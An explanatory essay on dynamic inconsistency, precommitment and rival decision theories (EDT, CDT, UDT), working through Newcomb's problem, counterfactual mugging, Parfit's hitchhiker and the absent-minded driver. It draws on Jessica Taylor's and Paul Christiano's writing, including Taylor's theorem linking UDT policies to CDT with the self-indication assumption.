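# Jessica Taylor on decision theory, dynamic inconsistency and precommitment

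## What is dynamic inconsistency, and where does it come from?

Dynamic inconsistency is a conflict between what an agent wants its later self to do and what that later self chooses. In an everyday case, someone decides on Tuesday not to drink whisky before the weekend, then drinks it on Wednesday. A less familiar kind arises in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. In this kind, the agent's preferences don't change and it makes no reasoning errors, but it still does something it would earlier have chosen to prevent.

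Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of artificial agents, works on decision theory among other subjects. In 2016 she proved a theorem about when choosing one act at a time is compatible with the best overall plan. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed the conflict between the two in *Decision theory and dynamic inconsistency*, a July 2022 essay on LessWrong, a forum where Taylor also publishes. He asks whether rival decision theories really disagree about how to choose or only describe agents that want different things.

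### Three rules for choosing

Most decision theories start from expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Here $a$ is an act, $s$ is a state of the world, and $U(a,s)$ is the utility of doing $a$ in that state. The theories differ in which probabilities go in the sum. $o$ denotes everything the agent has observed so far.

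Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it:

$$\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid a,o)\,U(a,s)$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells it to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause:

$$\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\,U(a,s)$$

The "do" marks the act as an intervention from outside, so the act is not evidence about its own causes. Fusco (2023) writes the two theories in nearly this way, with only the probability term differing.

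That one term can change which move an agent chooses. Suppose two people play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. They think so much alike that each expects a 90% chance of matching the other's move. An EDT agent counts its own move as evidence about the other player's, so cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, and it cooperates. A CDT agent can't influence the other player, so it uses the same probability $q$ of meeting a cooperator for both moves. Cooperating is then worth $3q$ and defecting $1+4q$, which is larger for every $q$, so it defects.

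Updateless decision theory (UDT) changes the options as well as the probabilities. A policy is a rule that assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to every possible observation. A UDT agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior beliefs, then follows it whatever it observes:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi \sum_s P(s\mid \pi)\,U(\pi,s),\qquad \text{then do } \pi^*(o)$$

$o$ does not appear to the right of the bar. The observation only determines which line of the policy to carry out. Evaluating whole policies, instead of single acts after an observation, is called policy selection. The theory goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which puts the reader in the place of a program that knows its own source code, has a string of memories and sensory data, and must pick an output.

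Dai's first version ignored the observation but still picked acts one by one, which turned out to be a flaw. The LessWrong encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates it with a coin flip. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have answered differently on the other face. Suppose the agent treats its answer on the other face as independent of its current choice, and thinks that answer is 80% likely to be "$10". Then asking for $10 has an expected value of $8 and asking for $20 only $4, so it asks for $10. An agent that compares whole policies chooses "always $20", because that pays $20, while "always $10" pays $10 and giving different answers on the two faces pays nothing.

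Policy selection has a drawback, though. Abram Demski's *Coherent Care* points out that CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs, while UDT also needs a prior, and that it is far from clear what a real agent's prior is or which mathematical truths it should already contain.

A precommitment is a step taken now that forces or guarantees a particular later act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the mild example of a worker who keeps failing to save and joins a payroll scheme that penalizes withdrawals, which makes spending the money less attractive. Its drastic example is Odysseus, who removed the choice by having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive.

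### What counts as an inconsistency

The test for dynamic inconsistency is an offer to commit. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if, given an early chance to fix a later choice, it strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make at the time. In symbols, let $a^*$ be the act the agent chooses after observing $o$, and let $V_0(a \text{ at } o)$ be the value, judged *ex ante* (from its beliefs before the observation), of a commitment to do $a$ if $o$ occurs. The agent is inconsistent if for some other act $a'$

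$$V_0(a' \text{ at } o) > V_0(a^* \text{ at } o).$$

The inequality is strict because an agent that was indifferent beforehand has nothing to object to later.

People often change their minds for good reasons, and most of these changes pass the test because of the condition "if $o$ occurs". LessWrong's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives the case of someone who thinks on Tuesday that smoking is worth the money, learns on Wednesday that it causes lung cancer, and drops the idea. This person is consistent, because on Tuesday they would already have said not to smoke if they learned that it causes cancer. The whisky drinker fails the test, because on Tuesday they had already foreseen the purchase and the temptation, and had decided that even then the bottle should stay shut.

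Whether inconsistency in this sense is a fault is a separate matter, and DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, doubts that rationality demands its absence.

### Preferences that shift as time passes

People value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. This alone causes no inconsistency. The trouble comes from the shape of the decline. Take a hyperbolic discount function, under which a reward of $A$ dollars at a delay of $D$ days has the present value

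$$V=\frac{A}{1+0.2D}$$

and let the agent choose between $60 on day 10 and $100 on day 15.

| Judged on | $60 on day 10 | $100 on day 15 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 60 / 3 = 20 | 100 / 4 = 25 | $100 |
| Day 7.5 | 60 / 1.5 = 40 | 100 / 2.5 = 40 | neither |
| Day 10 | 60 / 1 = 60 | 100 / 2 = 50 | $60 |

On day 0 the agent would sign a contract to wait for the $100, but on day 10 it takes the $60, even though it has learned nothing new. Its choice changes because it discounts the same five days of extra waiting more heavily as they get closer. They reduce the value of the larger reward relative to the smaller by a quarter when viewed from day 0, and by half when viewed from day 10.

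Exponential discounting multiplies value by a constant factor $\delta$ for each day of delay, so that $V=A\,\delta^{D}$. With $x$ days to go until the smaller reward, the agent compares $60\,\delta^{x}$ with $100\,\delta^{x+5}$. Dividing both by $\delta^{x}$ leaves 60 and $100\,\delta^{5}$, so the choice doesn't depend on $x$. If $\delta$ is 0.95, the second figure is about 77 and the agent always prefers to wait. If $\delta$ is 0.85, the figure is about 44 and the agent prefers the smaller reward from the start. This second agent is impatient, but its preference doesn't change over time.

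Economists often use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which is halfway between exponential and hyperbolic discounting. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) describe it with the factors 1, $\beta\delta$, $\beta\delta^2$ and so on. When $\beta$ is below 1, it acts as a one-off penalty on any reward that isn't immediate. While both rewards lie in the future, the penalty applies to both and doesn't affect which one is preferred. Once the smaller reward is available immediately, the penalty applies only to the larger one, and the preference can flip.

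The Stanford Encyclopedia cites psychological experiments suggesting that the discount curves of humans and other animals cross in many cases. The example above uses an exact hyperbola for convenience, but it requires only that the curves cross.

### Observations that split the agent from its plan

Now suppose that the agent values every outcome on Wednesday exactly as it did on Tuesday, and revises its beliefs by the book. It can still be inconsistent. To see how, write out the *ex ante* value of a policy in an ordinary problem:

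$$\sum_o P(o)\sum_s P(s\mid o,\pi(o))\;U(\pi(o),s)$$

Each possible observation contributes one term, and the act the policy assigns to that observation appears only in that term. So an agent that waits to see what happens and then chooses the best act will do what the best policy prescribes. This is why most of us never have to think about the difference between planning ahead and choosing on the spot.

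The argument relies on two assumptions: the probability of an observation doesn't depend on what the agent would do after making it, and what the agent would do after one observation doesn't affect its payoff after another. Both can fail when someone else anticipates the agent's behavior.

In an example from LessWrong's entry on UDT, Alice threatens to hunt down Bob if he steals from her. Suppose she loses 10 from a theft and another 5 if she carries out the threat, and that Bob steals with probability 0.8 from people who let thefts go and 0.05 from people who retaliate. Beforehand, the policy of retaliating has an expected loss of 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, against 0.8 × 10 = 8 for letting thefts go, so Alice would bind herself to retaliate if she could. Once Bob has stolen, she loses 15 if she retaliates and 10 if she doesn't, so if she now decides by CDT or EDT, she won't retaliate. Her preferences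 are the same, but she has learned which branch she is in and no longer counts the others, where all the benefit of retaliating was. Counterfactual mugging, where a predictor rewards an agent on one side of a coin only if it would have paid on the other, produces inconsistency for the same reason.

Christiano would dispute the claim that her preferences haven't changed. He imagines that at 7 a.m. there is a 50% chance of a bell ringing at 8. At 7 he cares equally about the Paul who will hear the bell and the Paul who will hear silence. At 8:01, having heard it, he would much rather the other Paul stubbed a toe than he did. This might only mean that he cared about himself all along and has now learned which possibility is real. To address that explanation, he supposes instead that at 7 someone duplicates him and sends the copies to two cities, only one of which has a bell. Before the copying,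 he knows that both copies will exist and cares about both. After the bell, each copy cares mostly about itself, which is hard to explain by a change of belief alone.

If Christiano is right, the inconsistency that comes from updating is a special case of the inconsistency that comes from shifting preferences, where the shift happens because the agent learns something rather than because time passes. But whether this holds depends on the agent. He grants that a mind could go on caring about worlds it has ruled out, and the bell example is much less convincing for someone who wants money only to give it away, since either copy would spend it equally well. Alice's case is also easier to describe without a shift in preferences. She can want to reduce her own losses throughout and still find, when the day comes, that retaliating no longer does so.

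An agent can also be dynamically inconsistent when its desires are stable and it learns nothing new. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers sequences of choices where the agent learns nothing relevant between them. He calls a plan choosable if the agent could rationally pick it from a menu of whole plans, and implementable if the agent could rationally take each step when the time comes. He finds that some forms of CDT allow plans that are choosable but not implementable.

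### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers and economists distinguish three ways an agent can respond to a foreseeable conflict between its current and later preferences. A naive agent ignores the conflict, picking the plan that looks best now and assuming it will carry it out. Lotito, in a survey of the economic literature, calls this myopic choice. A sophisticated agent predicts what its later self will choose and plans around it. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out, even where its preferences at the time favor something else.

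In the earlier choice between $60 and $100, suppose the agent can precommit on day 0 by locking in the later reward for a $10 fee, deducted from the $100. The naive agent declines because it expects to wait anyway, but on day 10 it takes the $60. The sophisticated agent knows that without the lock it will take the $60, which is worth 20 to it on day 0. The locked-in $90 is worth 22.5, so it pays the fee, and it would pay any fee below $20. The resolute agent also declines the lock, then waits and collects the full $100.

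If nobody offers a lock, the sophisticated agent ends up with $60 just like the naive one, except that it expected to. More generally, Groneck and colleagues treat it as an open question whether sophisticated savers always save more than naive ones. They note that if they do, campaigns to make people aware of their own inconsistency could usefully complement financial incentives.

Resolute choice does best in this example, but it needs a defense, because on day 10 the agent must turn down the option it then prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two. Michael Bratman holds that rational planners are under some pressure to stick with a plan that has nothing wrong with it and to avoid revisions they will later regret, which fits the would-be saver. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further, holding that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns overall,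 even when that way of deliberating prescribes an act that does not serve them best.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how much further that is. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink, the following afternoon, a toxin that causes one day of painful illness. You don't have to drink it to get the money, because the money arrives hours earlier. But if you can see that you will have no reason to drink in the afternoon, you will struggle to form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen say that the rational agent forms the intention, gets the money and then drinks. Many philosophers find this absurd. Bratman's concern with regret seems to give their view little support, since hardly anyone who already had the million dollars would regret not drinking.

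UDT closely resembles resolute choice, but differs in one way that matters for the cases decision theorists argue about. A resolute agent keeps to a plan it has actually made, while a UDT agent acts as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, including commitments about situations it hadn't thought of before facing them.

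## How do the theories fare on the standard cases, and what does Taylor conclude?

Four thought experiments recur in arguments about dynamic inconsistency. In each, a reliable predictor treats an agent according to what it expects the agent to do later. CDT, EDT and UDT agents would all choose the same commitment if offered one before the prediction, but their choices differ when it's time to act.

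| Case | Commitment all three want beforehand | CDT's later choice | EDT's later choice | UDT's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Transparent Newcomb | Leave the small box | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay the driver | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay on tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

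### Newcomb's problem

A predictor puts $1,000 in a clear box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in an opaque one. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor fills the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone, and its predictions are right 99% of the time. The predictor has already left when the agent chooses.

An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about the prediction. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box. It would do the same with any predictor whose accuracy is above 50.05%.

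A CDT agent can't affect what is already in the box, so it reasons as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the chance that the million is there, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. It therefore takes both and gets $11,000 on average.

Before the prediction, a CDT agent would pay up to $979,000 for a lock that forces it to take one box, because the lock would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing. Once the predictor has left, the same agent would pay up to $1,000 to have the lock removed. It has learned nothing about the boxes in the meantime, and the only difference is that its choice can no longer cause the prediction.

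The same point about timing limits what a CDT agent can gain by changing its own decision theory. A comment under *Can you control the past* describes two CDT agents who talk and adopt a better theory. They would then take one box if the predictor studied them after the talk, but would still take both if it made its prediction before the talk, even if it had foreseen how the talk would end.

### When the agent can see the money

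EDT handles Newcomb's problem without a lock, but it fails if the big box is transparent. In Christiano's version, the small box holds $1,000 and the big one holds $10,000 or nothing. The predictor fills the big box only if it expects the agent to leave the small box alone whatever it sees. If the predictor is again right 99% of the time, the four possible policies have these values:

| If the big box is full | If the big box is empty | Expected payoff |
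|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $9,900 |
| Take the small box | Take the small box | $1,100 |
| Leave the small box | Take the small box | $1,090 |
| Take the small box | Leave the small box | $110 |

A UDT agent picks the policy in the top row and sticks to it. An EDT agent would also like to follow that policy, but can't bring itself to do so after looking. In the original problem, taking one box was evidence that the million was there. Here the agent has already seen what is there, so its act tells it nothing more:

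$$P(\text{full}\mid \text{take small box, seen full})=P(\text{full}\mid \text{leave small box, seen full})=1$$

The same holds, with a probability of zero, if it has seen an empty box. The agent then compares $11,000 with $10,000, or $1,000 with nothing, so it takes the small box, as a CDT agent would. The predictor expects this and almost always leaves the big box empty.

Christiano points out that an EDT agent could avoid the problem by closing its eyes. It would then take only the big box and expect $9,900, so it should be willing to pay up to $8,800 for a blindfold. Once the predictor had left, a CDT agent would have no use for a blindfold, because it would take both boxes even while wearing one.

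UDT also has a drawback, because one time in a hundred the agent following the best policy finds the big box empty and leaves behind $1,000 it could have taken. Whether UDT actually requires this depends on the predictor's rule. A comment under *Coherent Care* recommends taking only the big box when both are full, but taking everything when the big one is empty. That policy is best if the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing the big box full, and it is then worth $9,910, slightly more than never taking the small box.

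A reader of Christiano's essay doubted that any predictor could be accurate here, because someone out to spite it could resolve to take both boxes if the big one was full and only the big one if it was empty. But the predictor's rule covers what the agent would do in either situation. The predictor would expect this agent to take both boxes if the big one was full, so it would leave the big box empty. The agent would then take only the big box, and the predictor would have made no mistake.

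Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure with higher stakes. A man is dying in the desert. A driver who is good at reading faces will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $100 when they arrive. Suppose he values his life at $1,000,000 and she reads people correctly 99% of the time. Being someone who pays is worth 0.99 × $999,900 = $989,901, and being someone who doesn't is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Once he is in town, though, paying costs him $100 and gains him nothing. If he follows CDT or EDT he won't pay, so the driver will probably leave him in the desert.

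Another of Christiano's readers thought the two problems were identical and felt that the hitchhiker should pay. They are identical only if the predictor ignores what the agent would do with an empty box, because a man left in the desert has no decision to make. The hitchhiker pays only if he has already been rescued, which may be why paying the driver feels like ordinary decency, while leaving $1,000 beside an empty box feels perverse. The difference doesn't help EDT or CDT, since by the time he reaches town his rescue is as settled as the contents of the box.

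### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays never receives anything. Omega, the usual name for the predictor in these puzzles, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega hands over $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Assuming that Omega predicts perfectly, the policy of paying is worth

$$0.5\times 10{,}000-0.5\times 100=4{,}950$$

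dollars *ex ante*. Once the agent has seen tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. LessWrong's entry on UDT notes that CDT and EDT agents refuse at that point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. The UDT agent pays.

The usual argument for paying in counterfactual mugging is that the agent would have committed to it before the coin flip. But an agent might have made no commitment and first hear of the game after the coin has landed tails. If it then finds itself paying, it has only lost $100, whereas an agent that finds itself taking one box in Newcomb's problem learns that the million is probably there.

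A defender of paying can answer that people judge decision methods in advance, and that a method looks defective at that point if someone using it would pay to have its later verdict overruled. This is a strong reason to adopt a policy of paying in any future game, but a weaker reason to pay after the coin has come up tails, especially at higher stakes. For example, the same calculation could favor letting Omega cut off your hand on tails because it would have saved your life on heads.

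DiGiovanni bases his doubts about consistency on "time-slice rationality", Hedden's (2015) view that a person at different times is not a single decision-maker. If that's right, the fact that your earlier self would have committed you to a different choice doesn't show that you are making a mistake now.

### Christiano's diagnosis

Christiano also treats the earlier and later agents as having separate aims, but he ends up more favorable to UDT. He starts with a creature whose goals change completely every midnight. On Monday it wants to create art and beauty, and it would like to prevent the change. On Tuesday it wants to create joy. It isn't irrational to pursue that goal, and it has no special reason to go back to Monday's projects.

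He thinks a person who sees that the big box is empty, like the Paul who hears the bell, stops caring about the versions of themselves who would have observed something else. A commitment would have served the person they were a minute ago, but that alone doesn't give them a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

This changes if they care about more than their own future. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the person twice in detail, once in front of a full box and once in front of an empty one. Someone who sees an empty box can't tell whether they are the real player or a simulation. Christiano gives a selfish player even odds of being real, so taking the small box is worth an expected $500 to them, while leaving it can only benefit someone else.

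An altruist who would be just as happy for another person to spend the money should see it differently. If they are the simulation, leaving the small box could get the real player $10,000, provided that the simulation facing the full box also leaves the small one. At even odds of being the simulation, this is worth $5,000, while taking the small box is worth at most $1,000. So the altruist leaves the small box even after taking into account that the other box is empty.

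In its extreme form, this reasoning applies to every observation. Whenever it matters how an agent would respond to an observation, an agent that makes the observation can wonder whether it exists only in someone's hypothetical. The agent then never fully updates on what it sees, and CDT, EDT and UDT all recommend the same acts.

One reader objected that a simulated player also needs a view about why someone is simulating them. The predictor might be running the opposite game, where it fills the big box only for people who would take the small one. In that game, leaving the small box would hurt the real player. The rules the player was told are presumably some evidence about which game it is, but Christiano's argument must assume something about the predictor's purpose, in addition to assuming that the player might be simulated.

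Commenters also questioned who gains from a commitment. Christiano argued that transparent Newcomb is an unusually clear case in which people should want to keep their earlier values, because those values are a reasonable compromise among the people they might become. But a person who sees a full box can collect the $10,000 whatever they would have done with an empty one. The commitment makes it more likely that such a person will exist, but doesn't make that person any better off. A commenter who made this objection agreed that committing was worthwhile, but thought that trades benefiting every later self produced only a small part of the gain. I give the objection more weight than the commenter did, because it is hard to call a bargain a compromise if some of the parties would refuse it.

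He is tentatively comfortable using UDT and no longer finds updating plausible as a fundamental principle of choice. But he doesn't think an agent's wish to have committed itself is much of an argument for leaving the small box. In Wiblin's interview with Christiano, he agreed that the dispute over updatelessness is largely semantic. Even so, a person in front of the empty box must either take the $1,000 or leave it, and on his account the right choice depends on whom they still care about.

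### Taylor's position

Taylor comes to these cases from the different problem of what it means for a program to consider doing something else. If an agent knows its own source code and the code is deterministic, only one act is logically possible, so asking what would happen if it took the other box means reasoning from a contradiction.

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor explores one answer, which is to let the agent's source code depend on its policy. To evaluate a policy, the agent imagines discovering that its code carries out that policy. She prefers this to imagining that the same code produces a different output, because it avoids the contradiction. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that considers taking one box imagines being a one-boxing program, and so also imagines that the predictor expected one-boxing. It therefore takes one box.

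In the discussion of that post, Taylor says she intends such an agent to be "logically updateful, while updateless about observations". Such an agent should leave the small box in Christiano's game, pay the driver, and pay Omega after an ordinary coin lands tails. It should not pay if Omega replaces the coin with the parity of a distant digit of pi and the agent has computed that digit. It then treats the answer as settled, so it has no reason to pay for a reward it would have received had the digit been different. A UDT agent whose prior leaves the digit open would pay. Taylor has since said that policy-dependent source code works less well than she thought when she wrote the post, so these answers reflect what she wanted from a theory more than a theory she now defends.

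Taylor is more skeptical of deliberate commitment. In *"Self-Blackmail" and Alternatives* (2025), she discusses a technique from a blogger called Ziz, who kept a file of promises to herself on the understanding that breaking even one would destroy the file's power forever. Each new promise was therefore backed by all the earlier ones. Ziz used the file to get more work done, and it lasted about half a year. Taylor has used a mild version to track her nicotine use, but thinks the technique is imprudent for anything ambitious.

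Taylor grants that precommitment could in theory correct hyperbolic discounting, but she objects that the self who makes a New Year's resolution has thought little about it and doesn't know how busy the year will be. This objection is weak in the four cases above, where the agent knows in advance exactly what it might see and what it would lose by each choice, but few real commitments are made with that knowledge.

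Taylor suggests making a "bet" on one's future behavior instead. Someone who expects to lift weights twice a week might buy a home gym, which is a good investment only if they use it. She suggests they ask whether they expect to follow through after buying it, and whether they would prefer the result to not having started. A reader replied that the gym was just another kind of financial blackmail. Taylor answered that she doesn't mean the wasted money to work as a punishment, and that the buyer should count it as an ordinary cost before deciding.

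She sees a stronger case for binding commitments between different agents, such as a car rental contract. Ideal agents might manage without a contract by reasoning about each other's decisions, as in timeless decision theory, a forerunner of UDT, but she calls this "computationally expensive at best". Parfit's hitchhiker would also benefit from an enforceable contract. If he could sign one in the desert, with a penalty above $100 for breaking it, he would pay in town even if he followed CDT, and the driver wouldn't have to read his face.

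## When does choosing one act at a time lead to the best policy?

In transparent Newcomb, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, agents that look first and then pick the best act do worse than agents that follow the best policy. In her 2016 post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, Taylor proved that the two ways of choosing are compatible for a broad class of problems, even for a CDT agent. The agent has to be unsure which of several identical-looking situations it is in, as in the standard example of a driver who can't remember how far he has come, and has to assign probabilities to those situations in a particular way.

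### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the problem in 1997, and *The absent minded driver* presented it to LessWrong readers as an example of time inconsistency. A man driving home will pass two exits that look the same, and by the time he reaches the second he will have forgotten the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0 to him, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1.

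He can't plan to act differently at the two exits, so his policy is a single probability $p$ of continuing. Its *ex ante* value is

$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1 and always exiting is worth nothing.

Now he reaches an exit and thinks again. His plan takes him to the first exit on every trip and to the second on two trips in three, so he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. If he asks which $p$ would be best from here on, he maximizes

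$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac{2}{5}(4-3p)$$

and gets $p=1/3$. He seems to want to abandon his plan, although he has learned nothing that he didn't expect to learn.

*Remarks on the absentminded driver* accepts that the driver's evaluations shift but argues that he only appears to be in danger of reneging. The calculation above mistakenly counts the second exit twice, which makes exiting look too attractive. When he imagines being at the first exit, he counts the effect of the new $p$ at both exits, and when he imagines being at the second, he counts its effect there again. Revising the 3/5 as the plan changes doesn't help, because he then settles at $p=4/9$, which is worth only about 1.19.

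### Taylor's theorem

Taylor's condition avoids the double counting by having the driver decide only what to do now. She states it for what she calls a memoryless Cartesian environment. "Memoryless" means that the agent's act can depend only on its current observation. "Cartesian" means that there is a clean boundary between agent and world, so that the agent contributes a policy and everything else belongs to the environment. Such an environment has eight pieces:

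| Piece | In the driver's case |
|---|---|
| A set of states | At the first exit, at the second exit, and the three ways the trip can end |
| A set of actions | Exit or continue |
| A set of observations | Only one, the sight of an exit |
| An initial state | At the first exit |
| A transition function, giving the chance of each next state after each act | Continuing at the first exit leads to the second, and any other move ends the trip |
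| An observation function, giving what the agent sees in each state | Both exits look the same |
| A set of terminal states, where the game stops | Left at the first exit, left at the second, drove past both |
| A utility function on terminal states | 0, 4 and 1 |

The agent observes, acts, and moves to a new state until it reaches a terminal one. Taylor assumes the expected number of steps is finite.

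The argument relies mainly on two quantities. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected utility of taking act $a$ once in state $s$ while following policy $\pi$ at every other step. This is the causal part, since the agent changes one act and takes its behavior at all other times as given. $F_\pi(s)$ is the expected number of times the agent is in state $s$ if it follows $\pi$. The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each possible world by the number of situations in it that match one's observation. Under SIA, an agent that sees $o$ gives each state matching $o$ a weight of $F_\pi(s)$.

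A policy is locally optimal if every act it might take, after any observation, is one of the best by these weights. In symbols, whenever $\pi(a\mid o)>0$,

$$a\in\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{s\,:\,s\text{ looks like }o}F_\pi(s)\,Q_\pi(s,a').$$

Taylor doesn't scale the weights to add up to 1. Scaling wouldn't change which act is best, and without scaling, an observation that never occurs has no weight and doesn't constrain the policy.

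For the driver with $p=2/3$, the weights are 1 and 2/3, or 3/5 and 2/5 after scaling. Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues at the first exit, he reaches the second, where his policy is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues at the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

No other policy passes. If he continued 90% of the time, he would probably be at the second exit more often, and exiting would look better, at 1.89 against 1.16. If he continued 10% of the time, he would almost certainly be at the first exit, and continuing would look better, at 3.45 against 0.36. At $p=2/3$ he is indifferent, so CDT with SIA gives him no reason to change this rate and no positive reason to choose it.

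To prove the general result, take any policy and shift a small probability $\varepsilon$ from act $b$ to act $a$ after observation $o$. Each time the agent sees $o$, there is a chance of $\varepsilon$ that the shift changes what it does, and the change is worth $Q_\pi(s,a)-Q_\pi(s,b)$. The chance that the shift changes two acts in the same run is of order $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is small. The total gain is therefore approximately

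$$\varepsilon\sum_{s\,:\,s\text{ looks like }o}F_\pi(s)\,\bigl[Q_\pi(s,a)-Q_\pi(s,b)\bigr].$$

This is the same comparison a CDT agent with SIA beliefs makes between the two acts. If the agent finds $a$ better but the policy sometimes takes $b$, shifting the policy slightly toward $a$ raises expected utility, so the policy wasn't the best. Every best policy is therefore locally optimal.

The proof also shows why CDT needs SIA in particular. CDT ignores the possibility that the agent will deviate in several places at once, which makes no difference when the change in policy is very small. But each visit to a state is a separate chance for the change to affect the outcome, and SIA counts every visit separately.

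Commenters on Taylor's post pointed out that the result already appears in Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 paper, and that Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry discussed it in the same year. Taylor's version also covers the predictor cases, provided the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

In counterfactual mugging, a CDT agent that has seen tails normally refuses to hand over $100. This can change if, when the coin lands heads, Omega predicts the agent's behavior by simulating it seeing tails. Under SIA, an agent that sees tails is then equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation. Paying costs $100 if it is real and earns the real agent $10,000 if it is simulated. The expected value of paying is therefore $4,950, the same as the *ex ante* value of the policy, so the CDT agent pays. Similarly, in transparent Newcomb, an agent that sees a full box can't be certain that the real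 box is full.

These results require the simulated agent to care about the real agent's money. Taylor's setup guarantees this, because utility depends only on how the game ends and every copy of the agent has the same utility function. The setup doesn't cover Christiano's selfish player, who wouldn't help the real player if he were the simulation.

### Bad policies that pass the test

The converse of the theorem is false, because a policy can fall short of the best one even when each act is the best choice given that policy. Wei Dai gives a version of the driver problem where leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 2. Suppose the driver's policy is always to exit. He then knows he is at the first exit, because he never reaches the second. If he continued, he would leave at the second exit, as his policy prescribes, and get 0. Exiting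 now gets him 1, so he exits, even though a policy of always continuing would get him 2.

In this version, continuing with probability $p$ is worth $1-p+2p^2$, which has its minimum, 0.875, at $p=1/4$. This worst policy also passes Taylor's test, because the driver is indifferent between exiting and continuing. A policy passes if no small change improves it to first order, which is true at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

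Taylor compares the problem to cooperative games, where players who all want the same thing can still be stuck with a poor outcome because none of them can improve it alone. The driver at the first exit and the driver at the second are like two players in this kind of game.

CDT can also overestimate the gain from a change. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) considers a driver whose home is off the second exit. If his policy is always to exit, CDT evaluates continuing by assuming he would do it once and then leave at the second exit. With the original payoffs this would be worth 4, but no policy achieves that, since he can't tell the exits apart. The calculation correctly shows that he should continue more often, but greatly overstates what he could gain.

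Finding the best policy is also harder than checking for local optimality. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that the policies CDT supports under SIA, which the paper calls "generalized thirding", are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the agent's maximization problem. These points satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes them as well suited to optimization algorithms, but states that it is NP-complete to tell whether some policy reaches a given target value or all policies fall short of it by a set margin. Nobody knows a fast general method for NP-complete problems.

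Taylor had hoped that a local description of UDT would lead to fast algorithms in some cases. She concludes that UDT can be seen as CDT with SIA plus "some method for making sure the resulting policy is globally optimal". Most of the computational difficulty lies in that method.

Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory, showed in a comment on the theorem that EDT does better in Dai's example. An EDT agent treats its act as evidence about what it does whenever it makes the same observation, so a driver who considers continuing imagines continuing at both exits. To get the right answer, he needs a different rule for beliefs, the self-sampling assumption (SSA). In Oesterheld's version, the agent gives each possible history its ordinary probability, conditional on the observation occurring at least once, then divides that probability equally among the points where the observation occurs.

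With $p=2/3$, a driver using SSA assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit, compared with 3/5 under SIA. If a trip reaches both exits, SSA splits its probability equally between them. EDT assigns each half the payoff of the whole trip, so together they count the trip once. The driver therefore maximizes the *ex ante* value. He continues with probability 2/3 in the original problem and always continues in Dai's.

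A reader objected that dividing the probabilities and then adding them back together accomplishes nothing. Oesterheld agreed that it was mathematically "nonsense" and said its only purpose was to give an EDT agent the beliefs about its own location that people expect it to have.

EDT with SSA can still settle on a worse policy when the agent makes different observations. Suppose an agent wakes once in a red room and once in a blue one, with no memory between them. It gets 2 for pressing a button both times, 1 for never pressing and 0 for pressing once. If its policy is never to press and it takes its behavior in the other room as given, it won't press in either room, because pressing in just one would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. An EDT agent could avoid this by treating its choice in the red room as evidence about its choice in the blue one, but Oesterheld cautions that his result no longer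 holds once such evidence is included, as Vincent Conitzer had shown. Dai accordingly ranks UDT above EDT with SSA, and EDT with SSA above CDT with SIA, by how well each coordinates an agent's choices.

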